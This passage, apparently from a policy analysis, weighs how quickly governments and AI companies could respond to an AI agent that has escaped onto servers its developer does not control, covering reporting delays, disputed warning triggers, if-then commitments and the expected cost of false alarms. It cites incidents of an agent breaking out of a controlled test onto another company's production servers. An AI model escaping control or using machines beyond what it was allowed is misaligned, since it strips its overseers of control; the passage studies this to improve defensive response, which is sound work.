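If a message sent on a Sunday is not read until Monday, the delay is bad but survivable, and no reply is needed if the engineers go and look. If a leader refuses to take a call for several days, as the Chinese president did in 1999, the agent keeps running for about as long as it would with no arrangements. The fast case without arrangements takes 12 hours, which is quicker than a channel that nobody staffs at weekends, but only because an American official was lucky enough to reach the right person in Beijing.

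A company that reports a day late loses more time than all the arrangements save in the fast case. OpenAI took at least 29 days after documenting the Medicare breach to tell Australia. With a delay that long, the channel and the if-then commitment would go unused for a month. A company may also not report at all. Some OpenAI employees knew about the hijacked German website for weeks before Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026).

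If the governments disagree over whether the event counts as a trigger, they lose the savings from both the trigger list and the if-then commitment, and the slow response takes 76 hours again instead of 23. Disputes are likely wherever a trigger depends on judgement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in production. The Hugging Face break-in began in a controlled test and ended on another company's production servers, so two honest officials could choose different levels.

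Officials may also have reasons not to acknowledge that a trigger has been met. In the European exercises, the government had funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure. Laws that apply only after confirmed harm, like California's rule on stolen weights, would also be slow, because the agent may not have hurt anyone by that Saturday night. A plain trigger, such as "the agent is running on a machine that the developer does not control", would be harder to dispute.

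The estimate that the if-then commitment saves 48 hours assumes that governments would take that long to choose a response without one. If they could choose in 12 hours, the commitment would save only 12, and the company's duty and the channel would each save about twice as much. The ranking at the top of the savings table is therefore uncertain. The finding about detection is more reliable because it rests on OpenAI's own log. The finding that a duty to notify matters only when its deadline is much shorter than a day is also more reliable.

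### The cost of a false alarm

The arrangements also speed up mistaken responses. Suppose the "escaped" copy is a file that an engineer put in the wrong account, and the company needs eight hours to work this out. In the fast case without arrangements, the response would take 12 hours, so the correction would arrive first. With the arrangements, Chinese engineers would disconnect the servers after five hours, three hours before anyone learned that the alarm was false.

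Whether that is acceptable depends on what the mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss if it is real and nobody acts, and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting at once is better on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If a real escape would do 100 times as much harm as a needless shutdown, governments should act whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. If the two would do equal harm, governments should wait until the alarm is more likely true than false.

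Disconnecting a rented server is in the first group, provided that engineers keep a copy of its contents and can switch it back on. Accusing another state, or attacking its networks in return, is in the second. The danger is greatest when the evidence is mixed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, then signs of foreign interference. A team that had promised to react within hours could easily have acted on the wrong explanation.

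An if-then commitment should therefore set short deadlines only for actions that governments can reverse, and no deadline for deciding who is to blame. People whose servers were shut down by mistake on Sunday could have them back on Monday, with compensation if the agreement provides for it.
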